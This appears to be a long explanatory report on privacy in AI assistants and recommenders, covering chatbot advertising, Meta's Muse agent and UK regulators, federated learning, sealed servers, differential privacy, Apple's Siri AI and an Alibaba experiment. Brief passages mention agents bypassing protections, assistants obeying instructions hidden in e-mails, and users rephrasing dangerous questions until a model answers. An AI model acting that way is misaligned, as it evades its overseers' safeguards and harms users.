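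With personalisation on, OpenAI can match an advertisement to the present conversation, to past ones and to the person's earlier responses to advertisements. If Ana asks for help choosing running shoes and sees an advertisement for running shoes, the company needs only contextual data. If she asks for a pasta recipe and sees an advertisement for knee supports because she mentioned a sore knee last month, the company has used a profile of her. The ICO report notes that language models might allow more proportionate advertising that relies on less detailed signals, and advertising based only on the current question would be an example. But contextual advertising is less private in a chatbot than beside a newspaper article, because people explain their circumstances when they want good advice, so a question can reveal more than a page visit.

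Some critics expect the limits to weaken. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned as the test began and wrote in the New York Times that people had confided medical fears and religious doubts to ChatGPT because they thought it had no other agenda. She expected the first advertisements to respect OpenAI's principles but worried that later ones might not, once revenue depended on them. Facebook's history partly supports her concern. But advertising pays for a service that hundreds of millions of people use for free, and banning advertisements would hurt those users more than subscribers.

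### Trackers in chatbots

A chatbot company can leak information about conversations even if it sells no advertising. Many websites contain trackers, pieces of code from firms such as Google or Meta that measure visits and show whether an advertisement brought a new customer. When Ana opens a conversation on a chatbot's website, a tracker can report the page's address along with a cookie that identifies her browser. It may also report the page's title, which is commonly a summary of the conversation's subject, such as "Leave after a miscarriage".

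In 2026 researchers at IMDEA, a group of research institutes in Madrid, studied trackers in nine chatbots. OpenAI's advertising limits don't address this kind of tracking. A firm can keep its promise never to sell conversations and still install a tracker for its own marketing that reveals to another company that a conversation took place. But a tracker's presence doesn't prove that anyone outside the firm read the conversation. The harm depends on whether the tracker receives only a record of the visit, or also a title or a link that opens the text. This is one of the easier problems to fix, since a chatbot works just as well without trackers on its conversation pages.

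### What Muse can read and do

Meta made a different promise about its next assistant, Muse. It says that it shows no advertisements in Muse and keeps conversations away from its advertising systems. Muse, which Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, is an agent, meaning that it carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that it reads the user's e-mail, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates, and pays with the user's card. It remembers preferences between sessions, keeps working after the user closes the app, and makes suggestions without being asked.

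An American who mentions hiking to Meta AI may then see advertisements for boots, but Meta says this won't happen if she mentions it to Muse. This is probably because few people would give a company access to their inbox on the terms they accept for a chatbot. Meta also has another way to earn money from Muse. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Meta will take a fee on transactions Muse helps bring about, and that shopping is Muse's most popular use, cited by a quarter of North American users.

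The fee does not resolve the worry about manipulation. Suppose Ana asks Muse for a kettle. One shop pays Meta a fee, and another sells the same kettle for £3 less and pays nothing. Even if her messages are kept out of the advertising system, Meta still has a reason to send her to the first shop. Privacy International's boxing gloves example raises the same problem, but the assistant can now also complete the purchase.

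Several of Muse's safeguards resemble what Privacy International has asked for, though nothing shows that Meta was responding to it. Each user gets a separate virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's data centre that holds the agent and the user's data. A system called Sentinel sits between this machine and the internet. It separates permission to read from permission to make changes, and sets time limits on both. Muse can do low-risk tasks alone but has to ask before doing anything consequential, and it cannot see stored passwords or card numbers. Every action is logged.

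These measures mainly protect users from outsiders and from the agent's own mistakes, not from Meta. Constantin points out that the promise about advertising is a policy the company could change, not a property of the system. Meta planned to add a confidential version later in 2026 that would prevent it from observing what happens in the user's workspace. Meta also trains its models on users' interactions unless they opt out.

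TechRadar's *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’* reports widespread criticism of how much data Muse can access. Even so, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up agents in the first six weeks, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026), and by early November Ingham put the total at 11 million. These figures count sign-ups, so they don't show how many people connected their e-mail or kept using the agent.

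### Muse in Britain

British regulators started work before the product arrived. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the ICO, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, set out how existing law applies to personal agents. The risks it named include sharing personal information in ways that users don't expect.

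On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers setting out what they expect of firms that bring agents to market (DRCF, 2026). In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) quotes their complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". He argues that the government has been slower than its regulators, because nobody senior has said how agents may use public services on a citizen's behalf.

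Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November, 11 weeks after the American launch. *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists retail partners including Marks & Spencer, Argos and Ocado. Users can connect their accounts with some of these retailers so that Muse can repeat an order. The wait is poor evidence that regulation delayed the launch, since Meta was releasing Muse country by country and had reached Australia only the week before.

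According to CMA (2026), Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer after several weeks of talks with the regulator. The CMA did not publish the changes or say which clauses they affected, and as Radar Digital notes, it gave no formal approval. The CMA warned in its statement that terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong, so the changes may have concerned Meta's liability for the agent's mistakes. Such changes would help someone whose agent booked the wrong flight, but would have little to do with privacy.

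Meta made its privacy commitment to the other regulator, the ICO. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says that Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which lets the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops. Regular checks suit a product that keeps changing better than a single inspection does. But the ICO has not said what Meta must report or how often. Meta could presumably also leave the scheme, since it is voluntary, although the ICO would keep its legal powers to demand information and impose fines.

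The same statement refers to a notice the ICO published in November, which reminds developers of consumer agents of their data protection responsibilities and sets out the regulator's initial expectations. As its title suggests, the notice restates existing duties and does not create new ones. The ICO was still gathering evidence at the time. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on agents in October and had also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about cases in which agents had bypassed protections or used channels without permission.

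Neither the CMA nor the ICO reported any reduction in what Muse can read. Much of the remaining protection depends on users. The regulators advise people to check how much the agent can do without asking and whether a permission covers one task or continues indefinitely, and to start with the most limited mode. Most people will ignore this sensible advice, judging by how few change settings elsewhere, so the default permissions will matter more.

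### Europe's later and smaller assistants

By late November 2026, press reports had said that Muse was available in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Singapore, Australia and the UK. None of these countries is in the EU. Privacy law may not be the reason, since Meta may not have got there yet, but European law does make Muse unusually awkward to offer. Muse can turn a user's saved Instagram videos into a holiday plan, and the Digital Markets Act restricts Meta from combining data from its different services without consent. Muse also reads e-mails written by people who have no contract with Meta.

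Privacy objections delayed Meta's AI plans in Europe by about a year but did not stop them. In June 2024, after noyb had filed complaints in 11 countries, the Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta paused the training and said it could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the time being. The assistant arrived in March 2025, at first as a text chatbot with fewer features than the American version. Two months later, after a German court had refused a consumer group's request for an injunction, Meta began the training and let people opt out through a form. noyb had wanted Meta to ask for consent first.

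Microsoft also released Recall later in the European Economic Area than elsewhere, and the European version lets people export their images to other companies' software. That feature serves competition more than privacy, since each exported copy must also be protected.

Sometimes a local order improves a product for everyone. At the end of March 2023, Italy's regulator made OpenAI block ChatGPT there, citing the lack of an age check and of legal grounds for training on personal data. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with clearer information, an age check, and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. In the same week, it gave users in all countries a switch that kept their conversations out of training. Such a simple control gave OpenAI little reason to build a separate Italian version. Companies are more likely to keep a change regional when it reduces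 their revenue, as Meta has with its limits on advertising based on conversations.

### How much the ICO achieved

In January 2026 the ICO published *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), which says that its work led to changes in generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. It adds that the estimated 18 million people in the UK who use AI will benefit. The page doesn't say what each company changed, but the likely cases are well known:

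| Company | What changed after the ICO intervened | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Recall became opt-in and gained stronger encryption in June 2024 | General release in April 2025 |
| Meta | Paused its plan to train AI on British users' public posts in June 2024 | Resumed in September 2024 with a simpler objection form |
| LinkedIn | Stopped training AI on British members' data in September 2024 | Resumed in November 2025, unless members opt out |

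The ICO's claim is strongest for LinkedIn. The company had turned on training for British members but not for those in the EU, and it stopped within days of press reports and contact from the ICO. No technical problem would otherwise explain the decision. With Meta, the ICO shares the credit with the Irish regulator and noyb, who were pressing the same objection at the time. It deserves least credit for Recall, if that is the Microsoft product it has in mind. The ICO began asking questions before Beaumont and other researchers published their findings, but Microsoft's redesign fixed the specific faults they had shown, though the regulator's interest probably made those faults harder to ignore.

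Two of the three changes were also temporary. The ICO says, accurately, that it stopped the use of data until companies could meet their legal obligations. LinkedIn trains AI on users' posts by default, though the public might take the ICO's statement to mean that it no longer does. The lasting gain is that people now have notice and a way to object. The figure of 18 million overstates how many people benefit, because it includes people who use none of these products.

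A larger claim followed in October 2026, when Stan reported that ten developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had made or promised changes after two years of scrutiny, such as clearer information and better ways for people to exercise their rights. The ICO had selected 11 companies, but paused its work with xAI when it opened a formal investigation into the Grok chatbot. Getting commitments from ten large firms without a court case is quick and cheap. But the total counts promises as well as finished changes, and the ICO is still checking whether the companies deliver. It also admits that current training practices still make it hard for developers to comply with the law.

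### When criticism changes little

Companies and regulators both publicise cases where objections led to changes, so the well-known examples make objections look more effective than they are. Some assistants have become less private. Until March 2025, American owners of three models of Amazon's Echo speaker could have the device convert their speech to text and send Amazon only the transcript. Amazon removed the option shortly before it released Alexa+, a version of its assistant based on generative AI, saying that the new features needed its data centres. Recordings of every request then had to go to Amazon, although owners could have them deleted after processing.

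Customers and the press complained, but Amazon did not bring the option back, saying that fewer than 0.03% of customers had used it. That is a fair reason not to rebuild a complicated feature, but the figure is weak evidence of how many people would have liked the option, because it was hard to find and existed only on certain devices in one country. Owners had no obvious way to fight the decision, because American law did not require local processing and no researcher had shown a security hole. They could only accept the change or unplug the speaker they had already bought.

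Anthropic also moved towards collecting more user data. Before August 2025 it did not normally train its models on consumers' conversations with Claude. It then showed users a window with a large button to accept new terms and, below it, a much smaller switch that allowed training and was already on. People who left it on also allowed Anthropic to keep their conversations for up to five years instead of 30 days. Critics compared the window to the consent screens that European regulators object to. Anthropic extended the deadline for choosing by ten days but left the switch on by default.

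## Designs that personalise while exposing less data

Microsoft's redesigned Recall still takes screenshots, but it keeps them encrypted on the owner's computer. Other designs also limit what a product's maker can see. A company can run its software on the user's device, or train a shared model on many devices without collecting their records (federated learning). It can process data on servers that even its own staff can't inspect, or add random noise to what it learns (differential privacy). Many products combine these designs.

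| Design | What leaves the device | Whom the user must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | Nothing, for the task itself | The maker of the device and its software | The largest models don't fit |
| Federated learning | Changes to a shared model | Whoever combines the changes | Engineers can't see the examples behind a mistake |
| Sealed cloud processing | The request and the personal data it needs, encrypted | The chip makers, and whoever writes and checks the server's code | Special hardware, and the company can't see failures or abuse |
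| Differential privacy | Noisy answers, or exact ones if a collector adds the noise | Only the device's software, or also the collector | Accuracy, above all for small groups |

### Processing on the device

A film recommender could run on Ana's phone. The company would send the phone a vector for every film, and the phone would multiply each one by Ana's vector, which it would keep. At 50 numbers per film and four bytes per number, a catalogue of 10,000 films takes up 2 MB. Ana would get the same list as before without sending the company her ratings. The company would still find out what she watched, because it has to send her the film.

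Private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique, can hide even a request of that kind. Apple uses it to let phones fetch ready-made images and emoji without revealing which ones they request. The server has to include every entry in its calculation, because skipping one would reveal that the phone hadn't requested it. Processing every entry is practical for small pictures but not for a catalogue of films.

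An assistant that runs entirely on a user's device is limited by the device's memory. Apple's most powerful on-device model is available only on recent products, and iPads and Macs need at least 12 GB of memory to run it (Apple, 2026). Apple's largest cloud model reportedly comes from a version of Google's Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training (Sullivan, 2026, *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*). Even at half a byte per parameter, a model of that size would take up 600 GB, fifty times the 12 GB minimum.

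### Federated learning

The company normally calculates the film vectors from everyone's ratings. In federated learning, the server instead sends the current vectors to many phones. Each phone uses them to predict its owner's ratings, compares the predictions with the actual ratings, works out how the vectors should change, and returns only the changes. The server averages these changes, updates the vectors and starts another round.

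Those changes can reveal a lot. The recommender predicted that Ana would give a film 4.5 stars. If she gives it 5, the error is 0.5, and her phone moves the film's vector by a small step (here a tenth) times the error times her taste vector:

$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times (0.8,\,-0.5) = (0.04,\,-0.025)$$

Her update changes only the film she rated, so the server can tell which film it was. The change is also a scaled-down copy of her taste vector. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed the same weakness in other models by reconstructing training pictures and text from the updates alone.

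Secure aggregation hides each phone's change by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose Ben gives the same film 3 stars, which makes his change on the first scale 0.018. The two phones share a secret number, such as 7. Ana's phone adds it and sends 7.04, while Ben's subtracts it and sends −6.982. The server can compute the total, 0.058, but not either person's change. Real groups need many more phones, because a server that controlled every phone except Ana's could subtract their changes from the total and recover hers.

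Federated learning itself seems to reduce accuracy very little. *Federated Collaborative Filtering* (Ammad-ud-din et al., 2019) found no loss compared with ordinary training of a recommender. Google's researchers reported in 2018 that a federated model for the company's phone keyboard predicted the next word slightly better than one trained on a server, because what people typed on their phones was better training data than what the server had. The bigger drawback is that engineers can't look at the sentence the model got wrong. The finished model may also memorise something unusual that one person typed, which secure aggregation doesn't prevent.

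### Sealed cloud processing

A model too large for a phone has to run in a data centre. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that cloud servers normally need unencrypted data to do anything useful with it. Some cryptographic methods can compute on encrypted data, but *AI Assistants* describes them as far from practical for large AI models. Companies therefore use trusted execution environments, areas of a computer that the chip isolates from the rest of the system, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner.

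Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how a user's device can check such a server before sending it anything:

1. The server's hardware signs a certificate stating exactly which code is running in the sealed area.
2. Ana's phone compares the code's fingerprint with the fingerprints of published code.
3. If they match, the phone encrypts her question so that only the sealed area can read it.
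4. The sealed area decrypts the question, runs the model and sends back an encrypted answer.

The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, argues that a service of this kind needs three properties: nobody can copy data off the machine, the software is what the user expects, and the user's device gets proof of the machine's state. The proof gives little protection by itself, because a certificate can be valid even if the code it covers quietly forwards every question to an advertiser. Somebody also has to read the code.

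Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, its system for processing AI requests on servers, in 2024. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements: the servers must keep nothing after answering, technical barriers must enforce the privacy promises, no administrator may have special access, an attacker must not be able to single out one person's requests, and outsiders must be able to inspect the software. At first the system ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026 the company extended it to Google's data centres, with processors from Intel and NVIDIA, because its most demanding tasks now use models built with Google's technology. Christoffel (2026) reports in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* that Apple tells users when a feature relies on Google's servers.

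Users now depend on more companies. In response, Apple keeps control of the software, records every Google machine in a ledger that nobody can alter without detection, and requires hardware from two independent manufacturers to verify the most sensitive parts. These measures make it hard for one dishonest supplier to betray users, but they also make the system more complicated, so mistakes are harder to find.

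Meta's system for using AI in WhatsApp shows how easily such mistakes occur. It runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA chips (*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, 2026). The security firm Trail of Bits audited it before launch and found several flaws that compromised its privacy (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Meta fixed them all. The episode is a good reason to trust sealed systems only after outsiders have tested them.

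Physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that intercepts data passing between a server's processor and its memory, using less than $1,000 of equipment. It extracts secret keys from Intel's and AMD's sealed systems. A remote hacker can't use it, but someone working in the data centre might. Apple says it does not rely on the chips' isolation alone to stop people with such access.

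More companies are adopting the approach anyway. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing sealed processing. He also describes a recent investigation that planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many AI providers, then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that offers only sealed processing. A prompt can leak on its way to a sealed machine, so this doesn't prove that anyone broke into one.

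### Differential privacy and the coin-flipping survey

Sealing a server hides the data but not the results. If a company publishes a total one day and the same total without Ana the next, anyone can subtract one from the other and learn her answer. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change a result. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in Ana's record. A procedure *M* that includes some randomness is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

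$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. At ε = 0, nobody's record affects the result, so it contains no information about anyone. At ε = ln 3, about 1.1, Ana's record can make a result at most three times as likely as it would be without her record.

The simplest example, randomised response, predates the definition. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 as a way of asking embarrassing questions. Suppose a streaming service wants to know how many people have watched a film about depression. Each phone gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. Ana's phone reports "yes" with probability 3/4 if she has watched the film and 1/4 if she hasn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3.

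A "yes" from Ana's phone is therefore weak evidence that she has watched the film. If 10% of people have watched it, her "yes" raises the chance that she has from 10% to 25%. She can plausibly deny having watched it, even to someone who obtains the company's whole database.

The company can still estimate the total. If a share π of people have watched the film, the expected share of "yes" answers is

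$$\lambda = \tfrac{3}{4}\pi + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-\pi) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi$$

Rearranging this gives the estimate 2λ − ½, so if 30% of phones report "yes", the company estimates that 10% of people have watched the film. With *n* people, the standard error, or typical size of the mistake, is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n}} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

That is at most 1 percentage point with 10,000 people and 10 points with 100. If the estimate is 10%, the true figure is probably between 8% and 12% with 10,000 people, but with 100 it could be anywhere from 0% to more than 25%.

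Small groups are hard to detect this way, even in large samples. Suppose 10,000 phones report in this way whether their owners are deaf, and 50 of the owners are. The estimated number of deaf owners has a standard error of about 87, so the company can hardly tell whether it has any deaf users. An ordinary survey of a random 10,000 users would have a standard error of about 7.

The loss is much smaller if phones send true answers to a trusted company that adds noise only to the final count. The same ε then typically makes the count wrong by one or two people, however many took part, so a count of 50 deaf users would remain useful. But the company would hold everyone's true answers, which many privacy advocates object to. Secure aggregation or a sealed server can add up the answers instead, so that the total needs little noise and the company sees no individual answers.

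Asking more questions weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. Ten answers at ln 3 each allow a result to be up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as likely depending on the person's data. Companies can therefore advertise differential privacy and still learn a lot. Tang and colleagues calculated in 2017 that Apple's first system allowed ε to reach 16 a day, which permits a factor of nearly nine million. Apple disputed adding up ε across different kinds of data.

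### What noise does to recommendations

Personalised recommendations depend on the details that distinguish one person from another, which differential privacy hides. Suppose a service used differential privacy at ε = ln 3 to keep its choice of film from revealing a viewer's own history. That history could then change the probability of any recommendation by at most a factor of three. If the service showed Hungarian documentaries to 1% of people who never watch them, it could show them to at most 3% of people who watch nothing else. Better engineering cannot remove this limit, because it follows from the definition of differential privacy.

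Useful private recommenders protect only the statistics computed across all users. McSherry and Mironov tried this on data from the first Netflix contest in *Differentially Private Recommender Systems* (2009). They added noise to statistics such as each film's average rating and how far people who like one film tend to like another. They combined these with each person's exact ratings, which could in principle stay on that person's device. Several of the contest's leading methods worked in this form without a significant loss of accuracy. The result supports Narayanan and Shmatikov's suggestion that Netflix could have run its second contest with such protection, though only for methods that can work with noisy statistics.

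Adding noise to each person's history can make recommendations much worse. When Müllner, Lex and colleagues (2024) did this with current recommenders in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Recommendation Accuracy and Popularity Bias*, nearly every user's recommendations changed and accuracy fell substantially. The recommendations also shifted towards popular items, especially for people who prefer unpopular ones. Noise obscures rare tastes more than common ones because fewer other people's data reflect them.

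Results from phone keyboards are more encouraging. Google reported in 2023 that it had deployed more than twenty differentially private language models, trained with federated learning, in its phone keyboard. But predicting the next word mostly depends on habits that millions of people share, so it is easier to do privately than recommending films to people who like obscure ones.

### What Siri reads, and where

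Apple's new Siri combines most of these techniques. Apple released it as Siri AI on 14 September 2026, as part of iOS 27, its new iPhone software. It can search a person's messages, e-mails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, and take actions in apps. It can also draw on other companies' apps if their developers connect them to Spotlight, the phone's search tool. When it drafts a message, it can imitate the tone and punctuation the user usually uses with that recipient.

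Sullivan describes an Apple demonstration in which a presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri looked up the schedule online, found a mention of coconut cookies in old messages, and drafted an invitation that included the recipe. It is hard to make an assistant collect only the data its purpose needs, because no company could have said in advance that planning a football party required a message about cookies.

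Apple lets Siri search widely on the phone but send little off it. Spotlight keeps its index of personal content on the device. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* explains that the phone may answer a request itself or send it to Private Cloud Compute, a sealed server that works out whether the answer needs the web, a model on the phone or information from the user's apps. The server might therefore receive the message about cookies, but it wouldn't need a copy of the whole inbox.

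Apple's promise to keep nothing covers only the content that Private Cloud Compute handles. By default, Apple still records the category of each request, whether it succeeded, and details of the device. If the user has turned on location for Siri, Apple also records their approximate location. It may keep these records for up to two years under a random identifier that changes several times an hour. Apple also stores search requests, such as those for an album or a fact, and uses them to improve its products unless the user finds the setting that stops this.

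iPhone and iPad users in the EU don't have the new Siri at all. Apple (2026) blames regulators, who it says refused to engage constructively on solutions that preserve privacy and security. But Apple planned to offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU, where it would read the same kinds of data. The Digital Markets Act covers the iPhone's and iPad's software but not the Mac's, so the dispute is probably about how much access Apple must give to competing assistants. Privacy is a real concern there, since a rival with the same access might protect it less well. It is also a convenient argument for a company that would rather not share.

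### The controls EFF asked for

In *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access in iOS 27* (Klosowski, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation accepts that the new Siri is far more powerful and arguably more useful than the old one, but notes that it requires deeper access. Apple has also merged Siri with Spotlight, so anyone who pulls down the screen to find an app is now using Siri too.

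EFF had campaigned for a simple way to keep the phone's AI out of a chosen app, even if the user lost some features. It found Apple's settings confusing at launch. Six weeks later, Apple added an "Exclude Apps" setting in iOS 27.2. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, counts this as granting one of the campaign's requests. Siri can't use information that an excluded app contributes, act inside the app, or use its data for suggestions elsewhere.

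The setting is opt-out, whereas EFF wants AI built into a device to stay out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. It also doesn't protect Ben if Ana leaves Siri on, a problem that CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* raises. The messaging service Signal responded on its own by updating its iPhone and Android apps to block AI agents from private chats by default, EFF reported on 24 November 2026 (Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*). Like Signal's earlier block on Recall, the update protects even people who have never opened a privacy setting.

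Apple also lets users set Siri to delete conversations after 30 days or a year instead of keeping them forever, according to Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts*. Users can turn on a log of the requests their phone sends to Private Cloud Compute, much like the log Privacy International wanted for assistants.

In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a reply on Apple's developer forum, a product manager says that organisations can turn off Apple's AI features individually but can't restrict the AI to features that run on the device. Turning the features off seems to have become less convenient for ordinary users. *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a commenter who says that iOS 26 had one switch for all of Apple's AI features, but that in iOS 27 people have to turn them off one by one.

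### Apple asks for training data

For years Apple presented itself as a company that could do without its users' data, and it promised not to use "our users' private personal data or user interactions" to train its foundation models, the large general models behind its AI features (Apple). *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) describes how the company relied partly on differential privacy and artificial examples to learn what people wanted. Apple wrote many artificial e-mails and sent descriptions of them to phones whose owners shared analytics. Each phone picked the description closest to its owner's recent e-mails and reported the choice with noise added. Apple learned which artificial e-mails were most realistic without receiving any real ones.

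Apple already asked for recordings and transcripts to improve Siri and dictation, but with iOS 27 it began asking to train its foundation models on them too. People who turn on Siri AI see a screen headed "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence", with the options "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now", according to Miller (2026), in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*. If they agree, under Apple's terms it also collects their conversation history in the new Siri app, which it otherwise can't read.

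Apple says it doesn't link the Siri data it requests to a person's account and that it takes steps to remove personal details (MacTechNews' *Siri AI und KI-Training*). But removing names is weak protection for detailed records, as the Netflix data showed. Someone who asks Siri about a sick relative may also mention the relative's name. Staff may review some of the data. Under the older version of the setting, only Apple's employees could listen to recordings, and Apple could keep the few it reviewed for more than two years (Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*).

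This consent screen is better than most because nothing is on until the user agrees, whereas Anthropic turned on its training switch in advance. "Not Now" is a poor label for a refusal, though, because it suggests that the user is only postponing the decision.

AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) concludes that Apple "realistically needs customer data" to make Siri work well. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Apple released the new Siri before it had any of this training data, so it could evidently build a working assistant without it. Apple has also published no comparison showing how much the data helps. Its request for the data is good evidence that it expects a benefit worth some damage to its reputation.

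The likely reason, which also limits differential privacy, is that engineers need to see individual failures to fix a model. Noisy totals can show that many people ask Siri to reschedule meetings, but not which sentence made it cancel a dentist's appointment instead. Artificial examples contain only the mistakes that somebody thought of. When an assistant processes everything on the phone or in a sealed server, its maker can't see its failures.

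However, Apple needs examples of failures from only some users. If 100 million people used Siri AI and 1% agreed to share theirs, Apple would have examples from a million people, which would be enough to find most common problems. As with audits based on a sample, small groups, such as people with rare accents, would be the hardest to serve. But a company can keep most users' data private and still learn a lot from those who don't mind sharing.

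Apple's long delays are weaker evidence that privacy held it back. Sullivan notes that Apple promised this Siri for two years and repeatedly postponed it. Strict privacy rules may have contributed, but in January 2026 Google (2026) announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini and still run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute. The lack of a good enough model therefore seems to have held Apple back more than the lack of access to its customers' messages. Apple solved that problem by relying on Google, which has collected far more data, so Siri is a poor test of what a whole industry could build with little data.

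### Whether the data should be used at all

Some objections would remain even if secrecy were perfect. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) find AI that runs entirely on a device less concerning, but doubt that sealed servers solve the problem for private messages. People who use encrypted messaging expect only the participants to have access to what they write, and an analysis published by Tech Policy Press found that sealed hardware does not meet that standard. The blog post *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* argues that people who want AI in their chats should at least run it locally.

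Other critics object to the use of personal data itself. EPIC's *CNN: I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* reports that Calli Schroeder of EPIC thinks it may be impossible to make an assistant that knows more about a person and still preserves privacy. A reviewer in Tom's Guide's *Siri AI may be privacy-first* found the personal features creepy despite Apple's safeguards. Suppose Ana's phone works out from her messages and searches that she is pregnant, and suggests baby names while a colleague is looking at the screen. Ana has lost control of private information even though no data has reached Apple and every server has worked as promised.

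As Sullivan points out, encryption also can't stop an assistant from following instructions that a stranger has hidden in an e-mail or a web page, so a sealed server would still run the whole attack.

Defenders reply that the risk should be compared with the risks people already accept. *Trustworthy privacy for AI* argues that letting developers use sealed AI systems poses no significantly greater risk than users take when they give an app their data. Ana can already search her messages by hand, and Ben accepted that when he wrote to her. If Siri finds the restaurant he recommended, it saves her a minute of scrolling. Also, people who can't get a private assistant may instead use one that stores everything.

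This reply is convincing when the worry is what the company will do with the data. A firm that never receives Ana's messages can't use them to sell advertising, lose them in a breach or hand them to a court. The reply is much less convincing about manipulation, since a company can just as easily use a sealed server to recommend the kettle that earns it a fee. Publishing the code helps with this only if someone examines it for dishonest advice as well as for leaks. The privacy researcher Florian Schaub told Sullivan that consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code, but openness at least lets researchers and regulators check a company's claims.

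Keeping conversations secret from the company can also put other people at risk. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded Signal, now runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposes AI companies' surveillance of their users. Those companies monitor conversations partly to catch people planning cyberattacks or other crimes. When only the user can read the conversations, the model can still refuse to help, but nobody at the company would notice a user who kept rephrasing a dangerous question until the model answered it.

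## What the lost data costs, and who pays

A company can keep personalising its product if it encrypts data or processes it on a phone. Other responses to privacy objections take the data away, so the recommender has to work without it. The largest published test of recommendation without that data took place at Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company, on an ordinary day in the summer of 2019.

### A day without personal data at Alibaba

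*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on the home page of Alibaba's shopping app, which is an endless list of recommended goods. The researchers randomly split 555,800 customers into two groups. For the treatment group, the recommender could not use demographic data or any record of past browsing, clicks and purchases. It could still use data about products and sellers, so it showed these customers what was popular.

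Customers in the treatment group clicked on 1.1% of the products they saw on the home page, compared with 4.5% in the control group, a fall of 75%. The value of what they bought there fell by 81%.

The list also became much narrower. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues), a second study of the same experiment, reports that 1,000 of the platform's two billion products received almost 90% of the home page views in the treatment group. Views of furniture and groceries roughly quadrupled, while views of clothes fell by 91%. Nearly everyone buys bin bags, but a particular dress suits few people, so a recommender without data about the customer does better recommending bin bags.

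USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary from one author's business school, reports that large, well-known sellers lost little and small, specialised ones lost most. A shop that sells left-handed scissors depends on software that can find left-handed people, because its scissors will never be among the 1,000 most popular products. Browsing and purchases fell most for women, people in smaller cities and towns, and customers newer to the site. The drop among newer customers is surprising because the company has less data about them to lose. Yuan and colleagues found that experienced customers adapted better, perhaps because they already knew how to find things for themselves.

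### The home page and the whole shop

USC Marshall describes the 81% as a decline in purchases, which readers could easily take to mean purchases across the whole site. It covers only the home page. Customers could still use the search bar, and the experiment left search unchanged. Yuan and colleagues give averages per customer for both routes, which can be added together:

| Average per customer | With personal data | Without | Change |
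|---|---|---|---|
| Home page orders | 0.022 | 0.003 | −86% |
| Home page spending | 1.363 | 0.257 | −81% |
| Search orders | 0.106 | 0.114 | +7% |
| Search spending | 9.109 | 9.693 | +6% |
| Orders by both routes | 0.128 | 0.117 | −9% |
| Spending by both routes | 10.472 | 9.950 | −5% |

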